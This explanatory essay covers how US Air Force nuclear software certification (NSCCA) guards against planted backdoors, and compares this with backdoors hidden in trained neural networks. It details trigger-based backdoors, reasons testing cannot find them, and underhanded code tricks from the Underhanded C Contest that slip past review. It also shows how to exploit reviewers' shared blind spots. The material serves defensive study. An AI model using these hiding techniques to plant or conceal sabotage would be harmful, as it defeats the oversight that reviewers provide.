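# Ruling out hidden sabotage in certified nuclear weapon software and in trained neural networks

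## What nuclear software certification has to rule out

Nuclear surety is the US military's term for the combined safety, security and control of its nuclear weapons. It covers software because computers carry many of the messages that ready a weapon for use, and the US Air Force has to certify such software before putting it into service. Much of this work resembles certifying aircraft or power plants, with engineers gathering evidence that the program does its job and fails safely. Unusually, for the software closest to the weapon, a team independent of the developer also searches for deliberate sabotage. The Air Force calls this review Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA).

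Someone with access to a neural network's training can also plant hidden behaviour in the network. The network's behaviour comes from training on examples, so a reviewer has no written program to read.

The rules for nuclear weapon software are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a sixty-page manual that the service amended in August 2022. The rules are still in use. In March 2026, the Department of Defense issued a request for information, *Nuclear Surety Cross Check Analysis (NSCCA)* (2026), asking industry about options for cross-checking the software of Sentinel, the Air Force's next land-based missile. According to Catanach's *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write* (2025), the Air Force Safety Center was rewriting the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish the new edition later that year. Details of the 2022 text may therefore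 change, though its foundation is much older.

### The four surety standards

That foundation is a set of four short standards that the Department of Defense sets for all its nuclear weapon systems. Each opens with the words "There shall be positive measures", and in the Air Force's 2022 text the measures have to do the following:

1. Prevent a weapon in an accident or incident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield (the threshold is the equivalent of four pounds of TNT).
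2. Prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.
3. Prevent inadvertent prearming, arming, launching or release, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones.
4. Ensure adequate security of the weapons.

The verbs have technical meanings. In a companion manual, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2020), launching means that a rocket motor has driven a missile with a nuclear warhead beyond the immediate area of its launch site.

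The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) has nearly identical standards for deliberate and inadvertent acts, with those two adjectives printed in capitals to mark the difference. The difference matters a great deal for how engineers can show compliance. For malfunctions before launch, the 1996 chapter limits the probability that failing components set off a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in 100,000 for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions. The chapter gives no number for deliberate acts, and it is hard to see what one would mean, because a programmer's decision to hide a launch command in the software is not a random event with a rate that engineers can estimate, as they can for the failure of a worn switch.

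The standard on deliberate acts applies to software developers as well as crews and commanders. A developer who writes software that will launch a missile on receipt of a secret code has arranged a deliberate launch without authority, perhaps years ahead. Certification therefore has to consider sabotage, because certifiers who treated every software defect as an honest mistake would not guard against such code. The Department of the Air Force describes its strictest review as "unique in its concern for malicious intent"; its other software evaluations assume that any deficiency was unintentional.

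An earlier Department of the Air Force instruction both directed studies of unauthorized launch and set out how to certify hardware, software and procedures. The Department of Defense later updated all four standards, as reported in *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, and officials presented the update as a way of joining surety to cybersecurity. The wording now in force may therefore differ from the list above. In the reissued instruction, the department says it will carry out its nuclear mission safely through "the prevention of deliberate unauthorized use."

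The Department of Defense's *The DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Elements* (1996) states that positive measures, such as design features, safety rules, procedures, physical security and coded controls, "do not provide absolute assurance against an accident or unauthorized act" but do provide "acceptable assurance". The Department of the Air Force makes a stronger claim for NSCCA, that software that has passed the review "cannot perform in any way" that might help cause a breach of nuclear safety. It matters whether any procedure could justify that claim.

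### Critical Signals, and who answers for them

To apply the standards to software, the Air Force has to specify which events inside a weapon system matter. It calls them Critical Signals, which are actions or messages that help ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. The 2022 text lists seven kinds.

- Authorize: entry of the code that permits the use of a warhead.
- Prearm: a first, reversible consent at the start of a nuclear mission.
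- Launch: activation of the rocket motors of a ground-launched weapon.
- Release: separation of a weapon from an aircraft.
- Arm: readying the weapon so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system.
- Navigation Validation: the check on the target's location before the fuze can work, together with protection of the targeting data.
- Safing Command: a message that puts the weapon in a state where even the final irreversible step will not detonate it.

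Each of these signals should begin with what the Air Force calls human intent, the action of an authorized person, and travel to the hardware. Software can originate or pass on a signal that no authorized person asked for, or it can fail to deliver a Safing Command after someone has withdrawn consent. The Department of the Air Force classifies any component capable of either as nuclear critical software, whether the cause would be an accident, an unauthorized act or malice.

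A lot of software handles a Critical Signal without being critical. For example, a converter might change a Prearm message from one digital format to another. If the message is encrypted and the converter cannot interpret it, the converter cannot alter it in any useful way, and the Air Force treats the converter as having no safety impact. A component is critical if it can interpret the signal, or change it so that a critical function starts wrongly or the system fails to return to a safe state.

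The definitions also treat a failure to launch differently from a failure to return to a safe state. If an authorized crew orders a launch and the missile stays in its silo, that is generally a reliability failure, not a safety failure. If a crew consents to prearming and then withdraws consent, but the software has frozen and the weapon stays prearmed, that is a safety failure. A saboteur who secretly disabled missiles would therefore do enormous strategic damage but mostly would not violate nuclear safety as defined, although NSCCA also checks that the software performs its nuclear functions correctly. Above all, certification has to rule out hidden ways to produce an unauthorized Critical Signal or to block a Safing Command.

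Four parties share the work. A program manager, acting through the system program office, is ultimately responsible for meeting the requirements and appoints the others who do the technical work. The Development Organization writes the software and documents its compliance. The Verification Organization, when the Air Force Safety Center requires one, checks the software and must stay independent of the developer. The Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch decides which requirements apply and approves the program's documents and the choice of Verification Organization. The Department of the Air Force makes the Chief of Safety, who is above the branch, responsible for guidance, direction and oversight of all nuclear surety matters.

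The program office picks the reviewer who could delay the weapon, which looks awkward because the office wants the weapon finished. The Safety Center's approval counterbalances this, as does a rule that the Verification Organization must report anything that looks like intentional sabotage directly to the Safety Center.

### Programs, networks and backdoors

A programmer writes *source code*, text in a programming language that other programmers can read. The Air Force recommends only Ada, C and C++ for new weapon software. A processor cannot run source code, so a *compiler*, which is itself a program, translates it into *object code*, the numeric machine instructions that the processor carries out. People review the source code, and their findings apply to the weapon only if the compiler translated it faithfully.

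A *neural network*, by contrast, turns its input into a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. The multipliers, along with some constants that the network adds on the way, are its *weights*, and they determine what the network does. Large networks have billions of them. In *training*, a program sets the weights by repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. A network does have source code, but that code only describes the arithmetic, so the same few pages could serve for a network that recognizes tanks and for one that recognizes cats.

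A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour in a program or neural network that appears only in response to a secret input or condition, called the *trigger*. An ordinary bug also appears only under certain conditions, but nobody chose them, and normal use or a good test tends to produce them eventually. Whoever plants a backdoor chooses the trigger, and will choose one that testers are unlikely to try.

### Why passing tests is not enough

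A missile must launch when it receives a valid authorization code, and it must not launch without one. Analytic Design Laboratories, a contractor seeking government money to build NSCCA tools, used this pair of requirements to explain why the review exists. The company called the second a negative requirement and remarked that such requirements "are said to be untestable". It had a financial interest in stressing the difficulty, but the logic holds regardless.

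A tester can check the positive requirement by entering valid codes. The set of valid codes is small and known to the tester, so a handful of successes under realistic conditions is real evidence. The negative requirement covers every other input, including all wrong codes, malformed messages and sequences of switch positions, in every combination with the time of day and the state left by earlier messages. A single launch in a test would refute it, but a test without a launch shows only that one particular input is harmless. The Air Force includes the negative requirement in NSCCA by demanding that the system perform its authorized functions on authorization "and nothing else".

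Now put a backdoor in the software. Somewhere in the program an instruction compares each incoming message with one secret value, 64 bits long, and sends the Launch signal if they match. Sixty-four bits is eight bytes, the space that eight letters of plain text take up. A tester who does not know the value can try them all:

- number of possible values: 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.845 × 10¹⁹
- time at a billion tests a second: 1.845 × 10¹⁰ seconds
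- at 3.156 × 10⁷ seconds to the year: about 585 years

A billion tests a second is optimistic, because the Department of the Air Force requires the final verification to run on production-equivalent hardware or on an emulation demonstrably equivalent to it. At a more plausible thousand tests a second, the search would take 585 million years.

Adding computers is of limited help, because a saboteur can use a longer trigger. A million machines, each running a billion tests a second, could try every 64-bit value in about five hours. Trying every 128-bit value would take them some 10¹⁶ years, and the longer trigger takes up only eight more bytes. A trigger can also be a series of individually harmless messages in a certain order, in which case the tester has to search through sequences of messages as well as single inputs.

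Random sampling fares no better, because a trillion randomly chosen inputs would have only about one chance in 18 million of including the 64-bit trigger. If all trillion passed, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about three inputs in a trillion cause a launch. That would be a strong result against random faults, but it would be as true of the sabotaged program as of a clean one. The bound applies to inputs that arrive by chance, and the person who planted the trigger will send that input on purpose. This is the practical reason the one-in-a-billion criteria for component malfunctions have no counterpart for sabotage.

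Testing is still useful. The Department of the Air Force considers methods that run the software more likely than inspection to detect anomalous behaviour, particularly in complex systems, which is plausible for accidental faults. Testing can even settle a negative requirement when there are few enough possibilities to test them all. The Air Force normally bars weapon software that affects Critical Signals from depending on a certain memory-management technique, because the technique keeps moving data to new addresses, but it allows the technique if the developer can test every possible combination of addresses. A tester can quickly run all 65,536 cases for a component with a 16-bit input and no memory of past inputs, but software that handles launch messages is rarely so simple.

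For the rest, assurance has to come from inspecting the software itself. The secret comparison that would take a tester 585 years to find is a line of source code, and a reviewer who reads it can see what it does for all 2⁶⁴ inputs without learning the secret value. The Air Force therefore has Verification Organizations evaluate source code, although there are theoretical limits on what any general method of analysing programs can decide. In practice, as Analytic Design Laboratories put it, "It is hard to know when to quit analyzing existing code." A trained network may contain no such line, because the comparison may be spread across the same weights that do everything else.

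## How reviewers inspect weapon code for sabotage

A nuclear weapon system contains far more software than a team can inspect for sabotage, so the Air Force first decides which parts need that inspection. The program office traces every Critical Signal from the point of human intent, such as a crew member's switch, to the hardware that acts on it. It lists every component on the route, what that component could do to the signal, and what protects the signal from interference. The office includes this analysis in its certification documents, and the Safety Center decides how close a review each component needs.

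### Three levels of review

Under Department of the Air Force guidelines, NSCCA should cover all nuclear critical software and any component that validates a Critical Signal. It should also cover software that shares memory with such a component, even if it has nothing to do with weapons, because a program that can write into another program's memory can change what that program does. This gives developers a good reason to keep critical software small and separate. A routine that draws maps needs the strictest review if it shares memory with the prearming code, but may need much less if it runs in its own protected partition.

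Software further from a Critical Signal gets one of two lighter reviews. *Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation* (NSATE) checks that a component meets the nuclear safety requirements. *Nuclear Safety Regression Testing* repeats existing tests after an update to check that the change has not disturbed a Critical Signal.

| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical subject | Software that starts, interprets, alters or validates a Critical Signal | Custom software that passes signals on; navigation data; test equipment | Updates that should not affect Critical Signals |
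| Who does it | Independent Verification Organization | Independent Verification Organization | The developer, or a body the program office names |
| Main question | Does the software do what it is authorized to do, and nothing else? | Does the software meet the safety requirements? | Has the update changed how signals behave? |
| Procedures | Reviewers must write their own search for sabotage | Reviewers may use the developer's | The developer's existing tests |
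| Looks for malice | Yes | No | No |

An NSATE team must be as independent as an NSCCA team, and it also finishes by rebuilding the program and comparing the result with the developer's copy. Unlike an NSCCA team, it assumes that deficiencies are mistakes. It may test the software with procedures that the developer supplied, which would be strange if the developer were under suspicion.

Navigation is an example of this sorting. A component that supplies position data normally gets an NSATE. If the weapon combines two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an inertial system and a radar, the individual sources may not need an NSATE, because a fault in one should make it disagree with the other. But the program that merges them will most likely need the full NSCCA, because a saboteur who controlled it could defeat both sources at once.

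Some software in the middle category would still interest a saboteur. The Department of the Air Force requires an NSATE for test equipment that could wrongly pass a damaged component meant to make the weapon safe. If someone rigged that equipment, its reviewers would be looking for honest errors, not sabotage. The review is presumably lighter because a false pass matters only if the component is also damaged. Whether software is checked for sabotage depends on its classification, so if the program office overlooks a way that a component can affect a Critical Signal, that component may never get such a check. The Safety Center can correct the classification, but it starts from the program office's analysis.

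### What the cross-check team does

An NSCCA runs throughout the weapon's development. The Verification Organization first turns the requirements in the certification plan into high-level goals, which the Air Force calls Nuclear Safety Objectives. It then breaks those into detailed Nuclear Safety Requirements and uses them to build its tests, inspections and tools. It must also show that every requirement in the plan leads to an objective and that every objective comes from a requirement. The Safety Center approves the plan before the team carries it out.

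One objective might be that the software sends the final irreversible signal, Launch or Release, only after two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident. Detailed requirements under it might be that the routine that sends the signal checks both affirmations itself, and that one affirmation arriving twice does not count as two. The team would then find every place in the program from which that routine can run, and test it with a single affirmation repeated. A team that suspects sabotage must also ask whether anything other than the two affirmations can satisfy the check.

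The certification plan does not list the tricks a saboteur might use, so tracing its requirements does not tell reviewers which tricks to look for. The Department of the Air Force therefore has the NSCCA team develop its own procedures that "actively seek out sabotage". If the developer has written procedures for the same purpose, the program office may give them to the reviewers only after the reviewers have finished their own. The developer never sees the reviewers' methods, because a saboteur who knew them in advance could write code to pass the inspection. For the same reason, the team's fault reports should not reveal which procedure found the fault.

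The team then reads the program's source code, and it must examine the version that the program office expects to certify. It may also use design documents and models, but it cannot rely on them alone. A design document describes what the developer says the software does, so it is unlikely to mention a hidden function.

It is less clear how much code reviewers read. By default, the team needs to analyse only the software under review, though it may ask for neighbouring software if it recognizes a potential safety impact. When the program office submits a modified version of certified software for NSCCA, the team must examine the changed lines and every component that interfaces with the modified program. Analytic Design Laboratories described a narrower practice in a funding proposal. It said that reviewers once considered the whole program from end to end, but that tight budgets had limited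 them to changes and their effects on older code, and that they had missed problems as a result. The proposal is weak evidence about current reviews because it is undated and the company was selling a remedy. The risk it describes is real, though, because a saboteur can split a hidden function between an old, already approved module and a small later change that looks harmless.

The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A*, a military standard on nuclear certification, also states that software which has passed NSCCA cannot contribute to a safety violation. Its definition of NSCCA concerns unintended functions and does not mention malicious intent. The standard allows either NSCCA or ordinary independent verification for nuclear critical software, whereas the current guidelines require NSCCA for all such software.

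The team then runs the program on production-equivalent hardware or an emulation of it, with data that represent operational use. The same source code can behave differently on two machines, for example if they store numbers differently or run several tasks in a different order. Running the program on the real processor also tests the compiled code, which reviewers don't see when they read the source. Realistic data are good at exposing faults that a crew would encounter, but they are unlikely to include a saboteur's trigger. The Air Force also recommends *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of odd or malformed inputs, mainly to help measure which code the tests have reached.

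The team writes up its findings in *discrepancy reports*. Ordinary reports go to the program office, and the Safety Center or its delegate judges whether each one affects safety. The Department of the Air Force requires both NSCCA and NSATE teams to report apparent sabotage directly to the Safety Center, even though NSATE teams are not asked to look for it.

### Coding rules that help the reader

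Inspection would be hopeless if developers could write code in any form they liked. The Air Force restricts that form, and several of the restrictions make more sense as aids to reviewers looking for sabotage than as ordinary engineering rules.

All source code should be intelligible and easy to audit, including code that a tool has generated. Engineers often draw a control system as a diagram and use a program to turn it into source code, which can be long, repetitive and full of meaningless names. A reviewer who accepted the diagram instead would be trusting the generator and everyone who could have edited its output. The rule also shifts the burden of proof, because reviewers can distrust code simply for being hard to understand. For that reason, *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US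 government, sets aside code that is obviously hard to understand. That leaves the harder case of code that looks clear but isn't.

The lowest-level components that start or pass on a Critical Signal must be single-purpose. If the routine that sends Prearm does nothing else, a reviewer can list every place that calls it and check whether each call is legitimate. A routine that also updated a display and wrote to a log would have many legitimate callers, making an illegitimate one easier to miss. These routines must also check the system's state and all preconditions themselves before acting, so a reviewer can see the conditions next to the action.

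Software may not modify its own instructions or those of any other application, because the program that runs could then differ from the one a reviewer read. The Air Force reinforces this rule with hardware protection that prevents the processor from overwriting instructions or executing data. The Air Force also prohibits just-in-time compilation, which produces machine instructions while the program is running, because those instructions can vary from one run to the next.

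The rule on the Prearm signal goes further by denying a saboteur a ready-made signal. Neither the source code nor the configuration files may contain the signal's bit pattern in directly usable form. The software may assemble the pattern only as a result of operator action, and must overwrite it after sending it. So a malicious routine that ran before the operator acted should find no finished signal to send. Reviewers still have to confirm that nothing else in the program can trigger the assembly, but they can concentrate on one short stretch of code. The rule covers only sending the signal, so it would not stop sabotage that blocked a Safing Command.

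The Department of the Air Force also prohibits global variables, which any part of a program can change, and forbids programs from requesting new memory after startup. Developers must follow an established coding standard and should use an automatic tool to check their code against it. These rules reduce the number of places a reviewer has to check.

Developers may use open-source or commercial software only after a full review of its source code. However, the *real-time operating system*, the underlying program that decides which task runs when, need not be analysed at that level if it meets separate conditions. One is that the manufacturer must have sold it for at least five years, with regular fixes and few changes to its core. Years of use by many customers are good evidence that ordinary faults have been found but, like random tests, much weaker evidence against a backdoor.

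### What statement coverage proves

Weapon software is not allowed to contain unused code. Code that no legitimate operation reaches is the natural place to hide sabotage, and even unused code left in without malice may run by accident after a fault. The Air Force prefers to enforce the rule with *statement coverage testing*, in which a tool records which statements run during the tests. If a statement never runs, either the tests are incomplete or the statement should not be there. The Department of the Air Force calls this testing "a conclusive method for proving that software does not contain unused code".

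The claim holds for unused code. If a test that represents real operation has run a statement, the statement is in use. The method is also effective against the simplest backdoor, a block of malicious instructions that runs only when the program receives a secret value. Ordinary tests would not supply the value, so the block would show up as code that had never run, and someone would have to explain it.

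Statement coverage cannot establish that a statement behaves correctly every time it runs. Consider a function in the C language that checks whether a measurement is close enough to its expected value:

```c
int within_limit(int difference, int limit) {
    return abs(difference) <= limit;
}
```

The function being tested uses `abs` to remove any minus sign from the difference, so −3 becomes 3, and returns yes if the result is no bigger than the limit. With a limit of 50, a tester tries a difference of 3 and gets yes, then tries 400 and gets no. These tests run the function's only statement, so coverage is complete. A stricter coverage measure would not reveal a hidden branch either, because there is none.

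On most computers an `int` has 32 bits and can hold any whole number from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The range has one more negative number than positive ones, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart. C does not define what `abs` returns for that number, but typically it returns the same negative number. Since −2,147,483,648 is less than 50, the function then reports the largest possible error as acceptable. It answers correctly for the other 4,294,967,295 values.

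A million tests with random differences would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting the bad value. At a million tests a second, a tester could try every value in 72 minutes, but this would take far longer if the answer depended on several such numbers together. This flaw is also well known. Careful testers try the extreme values of every input, and many analysis tools warn about it, so a saboteur would prefer an ordinary value.

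The exemptions from the rule on unused code leave another gap. Developers may keep code that is hard to test because it handles rare errors or very specific hardware conditions, as long as they document it for the certifiers. Weapon software needs such code to detect faults and respond to them safely. But this makes odd-looking code easiest to justify in the parts of the program that are tested least.

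### How well readers find deliberate flaws

Where coverage doesn't help, finding sabotage depends entirely on the reviewer reading the code. Much of the public evidence on how well reviewers do this comes from programming contests, one of which set a task very close to nuclear certification.

Scott Craver, a computer engineer at Binghamton University, ran the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write short, clear C programs that secretly misbehave. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) describes that year's scenario, in which two countries have agreed to dismantle warheads. Inspectors want proof that each object is a real warhead, but the owner does not want them to see its gamma-ray spectrum, the pattern of radiation at different energies, because it contains design secrets. The countries agree on an *information barrier*, a computer that compares the spectrum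 with a reference and displays only yes or no. Contestants had to write comparison code that generally worked properly but displayed yes for a fake under conditions the owner could arrange.

The setting is realistic. According to *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021), engineers have built prototype information barriers in the United States, under a joint British and Norwegian programme, and for an initiative between Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the non-profit group that sponsored the contest's 2015 round, said in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that no standards then existed for writing or reviewing such code. The US Air Force did have rules for its own weapons.

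More than 40 entries came in, and about a third used the same trick. When a computer divides zero by zero, the result is a special value called NaN, for "not a number". Arithmetic on a NaN usually gives another NaN, and checking whether a NaN is less than a number always gives "false". Peter Eastman's entry calculated how well two spectra matched. Its final line returned no if the score was less than the threshold, and yes otherwise. If the tested object gave no reading above the normal background at any energy, the score became NaN, the comparison was false, and the program reported a warhead. The final line runs every time anyone uses the program, so coverage testing would find nothing wrong.

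The judges were not impressed by most NaN entries, partly because experienced C programmers notice a division without a check for zero. Some contestants expected this and added checks that didn't work. Michael Dunphy's program set an error flag whenever it met an invalid number, but because one character was missing from a declaration, the function changed only its own copy of the flag and the error never reached the rest of the program. Seeing the check might well make a reader less suspicious. Ghislain Lemaur hid his flaw in the routine that writes the log, where a message of exactly the right length overflowed into a number that the comparison used.

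Several of these entries would have broken the Air Force's coding rules. Lemaur's depended on global variables, Eastman's requested memory at every comparison, and an entry by Gregory Stewart went wrong only after it had used up its initial memory and requested more. Reviewers applying the rules would have rejected all three without discovering the trick, which is a point in favour of strict rules, even ones that look pedantic.

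Linus Åkesson's winning program compared two spectra in a standard way, but two of its files defined the number type `float_t` differently. One file defined it as an eight-byte number. The other took its definition from the standard mathematics library, where it is a four-byte number by default. When the first file passed a list of eight-byte numbers to a function in the second, the function read each one as two four-byte numbers. As a result, it compared only the first half of the spectrum, and it reduced the differences between readings so much that 10 and 1,000 came out nearly the same. A country could therefore remove most of the fissile material, add something else that produced radiation in the ignored half, and still pass.

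Each file is correct when read alone. The comparison functions that Craver printed contain no suspicious constant, unused block or global variable, and he wrote that if a reader misses the type confusion, nothing in the remaining code looks even slightly suspicious. A whole-program checking tool that compared the two definitions might have caught the mismatch. A tester who altered one part of the spectrum at a time might also have caught it, because changes in the upper half would not have affected the comparison. A team that also runs the code therefore has a better chance of catching the sabotage than one that only reads it, provided someone thinks of that test.

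The contest shows that a skilled programmer can hide a useful flaw in about 60 readable lines, but it does not give a failure rate for reviewers. The judges knew that every program contained a flaw, and they scored how innocent each one looked. Craver did not measure how often trained reviewers could pick out the sabotaged programs from a mix of honest and sabotaged ones. An NSCCA team has more time than a casual reader and works under much stricter rules, but it also has far more code to review.

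Wheeler was more hopeful. He collected examples from several contests, along with a 2003 attempt to insert malicious code into the Linux operating system by writing `=` where a reader would expect `==`. In C, `=` changes a value, while `==` only compares two values. He found that many examples relied on a small number of known confusions. After examining one 2004 contest in detail, he concluded that a few simple countermeasures could significantly reduce the risk. These include automatically reformatting the code, using tools that warn about suspect constructions, and colouring the text so that comments stand out from instructions.

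Wheeler himself opened one deceptive Python program in an editor that coloured the code and did not notice the small colour differences that revealed the trick. The 2004 contestants were also not trying to beat his countermeasures, whereas a saboteur inside a weapons program would know which tools the project uses. Wheeler expected that blocking the familiar tricks would make many others easier for people to spot, which is plausible, but he did not claim that it would stop every future attack. In a contest for cryptographic software, many winners exploited technical weaknesses that only specialists would recognize, so he concluded that specialists must review such code.

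Even when a reviewer finds the flaw, it may be unclear whether it was deliberate. Craver awarded extra points for bugs that could pass as honest mistakes, and Åkesson's *Faking Fissile Material* (2016) described the aim as a program that would pass a code review and whose hidden behaviour could be explained away as a bug. Two clashing definitions of a number type are the kind of error that honest programmers make. An NSCCA team that found them would probably file an ordinary discrepancy report, and the developer would correct the code. Nobody would have a particular reason to recheck the programmer's other work.

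## Insiders and the separation of duties

A programmer who makes a planted flaw look like an honest mistake may well get it past a careful reviewer, so certification also depends on limiting what any one person can do. To get a backdoor into a weapon, an insider at the developer has to write it, get it past the reviewers, and make sure the Air Force installs the version containing it. *Separation of duties* assigns such steps to different people, so that one dishonest employee cannot complete them all. Several people working together can still defeat this safeguard, but each person the saboteur approaches might refuse or report the plot.

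### Keeping reviewers apart from developers

The Department of the Air Force requires an NSCCA team to be managerially, financially and technically independent of the developer. In ordinary engineering usage, managerial independence means that the reviewers' own managers decide what to examine and when to report a problem. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the reviewers' budget, so it cannot stop an inquiry by cutting off funding. Technical independence means that the reviewers had no part in writing the software and work out for themselves what it does.

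The Air Force gives the most detail on managerial independence. The developer and the reviewers cannot belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, they may not share a manager below the commander of a major command (one of the Air Force's largest divisions) or the director of an agency. A saboteur's supervisor therefore has no authority to make the reviewers drop a finding.

People can still carry knowledge from one side to the other by changing jobs. After someone leaves the review team, the developer must wait three years, or the time between the last two operational releases if that is longer, before engaging that person on the same program. The wait is ten years if a missile's software came out in 2012 and again in 2022, but only three for software released every year. The delay gives the reviewers time to change the tests that a departing colleague knows about, and makes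 it harder for the developer to reward a lenient reviewer with a job. However, the developer may hire the reviewer immediately for a different program, so the prospect of a job could still influence a review.

There is no equivalent waiting period for a programmer who leaves the developer and wants to join the reviewers. They might then check code that they or their friends wrote. Technical independence ought to prevent this, but a fixed waiting period would be easier to enforce.

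Everyone on the review team also signs a nondisclosure agreement covering the team's requirements, procedures and methods. The agreement can deter leaks but cannot detect them. The team must also explain in its final report how it avoided passing any of this information to the developer.

### How much an extra reviewer helps

Reviewers' independence matters because it can greatly reduce the chance that they all miss the same planted flaw. As an invented example, suppose each of three reviewers misses 30 percent of such flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent.

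Now suppose that 10 of those 30 percentage points come from a blind spot that all three share, perhaps a kind of type confusion that none of them has met before. Each reviewer is exactly as good as before, but the joint result changes:

- flaws in the shared blind spot, which everyone misses: 10 percent of the total
- other flaws: 90 percent of the total, of which each reviewer misses 20 in 90, or about 22.2 percent
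- other flaws that all three miss: 0.222³ ≈ 1.1 percent of that 90 percent, or about 1 percent of the total
- flaws that all three miss: 10 + 1 ≈ 11 percent

The team now misses four times as many flaws. A fourth reviewer with the same habits would reduce the share missed only to 10.2 percent, and no number of similar reviewers could bring it below 10. A reviewer who found half the flaws in the blind spot and nothing else would reduce it to about 6 percent. Choosing people and tools for their differences is therefore worthwhile, even if some look weaker on their own. Putting reviewers in separate companies does not guarantee such differences, because the engineers may have learned from the same textbooks and bought the same analysis tools.

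The arithmetic also depends on flaws occurring at random, but a saboteur chooses them. A saboteur who knew the reviewers' shared blind spot would put every flaw there, and all three reviewers would miss them. Keeping the tests secret makes the blind spot harder to find.

A saboteur can also try repeatedly. If each flaw independently has a 2.7 percent chance of surviving review, a programmer who plants ten has about a 24 percent chance of getting at least one through. The reviewers would probably find most of the ten, and the pattern could expose the programmer, but only if someone compares the discoveries instead of treating each as an ordinary bug. If the saboteur bribes one of the three reviewers, each flaw's chance of survival rises to 9 percent.

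### Protecting the review itself

An insider can sabotage the review instead of the weapon's code. A tester could alter a tool so that it skips one file, for example, or delete a fault report. The Department of the Air Force therefore requires NSCCA teams to protect their own work against sabotage. The team sets out its measures in the verification plan, and the program office reports on compliance at a review held at least once a year.

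The Air Force leaves most of these measures to the plan, but it requires a "secure, non-repudiable" system for recording versions. *Non-repudiable* means people cannot plausibly deny a change recorded under their names. Commonly, each engineer signs every change with a secret digital key. The signature depends on the exact contents of the file, so it no longer matches if anyone later edits the file or its history. The system must cover the team's tools and test procedures as well as the weapon's source code, and auditors check that the team used only tools it had reviewed.

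Signed change records make it hard to swap a file unnoticed or shift blame to a colleague. They cannot show whether a change was malicious, and a signature identifies the key, not necessarily the person who used it.

Testing facilities are a weaker point. Realistic weapon hardware is scarce, so the Air Force lets developers and NSCCA teams share a laboratory if the sharing is justified and the government approves the oversight. They may not use it at the same time, and the NSCCA team must explain how it preserved its independence. Without these precautions, a developer's technician could leave behind test equipment altered to produce whatever results the saboteur wants.

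### Rules for people who handle weapons

The best-known nuclear safeguard against insiders is the *two-person concept*. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) applies it to units that operate, maintain, guard or move nuclear weapons and certain certified components. These units mark out *no-lone zones*, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Both must know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. A lone person with the opportunity to tamper with a weapon violates the rule, even without touching anything.

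The same instruction separates duties for tamper-evident seals. Only a two-person team may install a seal, and the people who store and count the seals may not be responsible for installing them. A technician who secretly opened a sealed component would have to get a replacement seal from someone else.

This approach only partly carries over to software. A trained partner can see a technician open the wrong panel, but someone watching Åkesson type his winning contest program would have seen two reasonable definitions in two different files. If developers required two people to approve every change, nobody could alter the program alone, but the second person would still have to understand the change to notice sabotage in it.

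Members of a two-person team must also be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people for nuclear duties. The Department of Defense's 1996 rules required continual evaluation of people involved in nuclear operations, because someone who was trustworthy when hired may not remain so. The department certified weapon software through a separate process. The Air Force's independence rules for software reviewers require the nondisclosure agreement but do not mention the reliability program, although programmers and reviewers may undergo security checks under other rules.

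Officials can also bypass personnel controls. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Contract and Security Concerns at the National Nuclear Security Administration's W88 Alteration* (2023) described how a program official and a subcontractor had accommodated a federal employee who was under formal inquiry. The employee had unescorted access to the subcontractor's site, where nuclear weapons work and classified activities took place. The inspectors called this a security risk. The case shows how accommodating one person can undo a general rule about access, though it is not evidence of sabotage.

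*Unauthorized launch analysis* covers the same danger across an entire weapon system. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) defines an unauthorized launch as the deliberate launch or release of a missile or bomb, other than jettisoning, before an emergency war order. Analysts search the system's design and operation for human actions that could defeat its safeguards. They begin once they have enough design data and update the analysis as the weapon changes. A separate group that judges compliance with the standard on deliberate acts then uses their reports to recommend changes to the design or procedures. Only people who need the reports may see them, since a list of ways to launch a missile without permission would be useful to an insider.

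The analysis covers launch equipment and support systems as well as the missile. It could show, for example, that one maintenance worker can both load software and disable the alarm that would detect a wrong version. NSCCA reviewers who looked only at the software would have no reason to notice that. But analysts who assume the software works as documented will not find a hidden command, so the two kinds of study complement each other. The Department of Defense accepts that analysts cannot eliminate the chance of an unauthorized launch and asks them to minimize it.

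### Two insertions that worked

The best-documented cases of trusted people planting malicious code come from outside nuclear weapons programs. Roger Duronio was a systems administrator at the brokerage firm UBS PaineWebber. He planted a *logic bomb*, code that stays inactive until a set time or condition, and resigned in February 2002. On March 4 the code began deleting files on more than 1,000 of the firm's computers. Prosecutors said he was angry about his bonus and had bought options that would pay off if UBS's share price fell. Repairs cost the firm more than $3 million. A jury convicted him in 2006, and a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

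Duronio's job allowed him to install programs across the network, so he did not need to deceive a reviewer. A rule that someone else must check and install an administrator's code would have forced him to find an accomplice or disguise what his code did. Continual evaluation might also have revealed his grievance, but many employees are angry about their pay and very few sabotage their employers.

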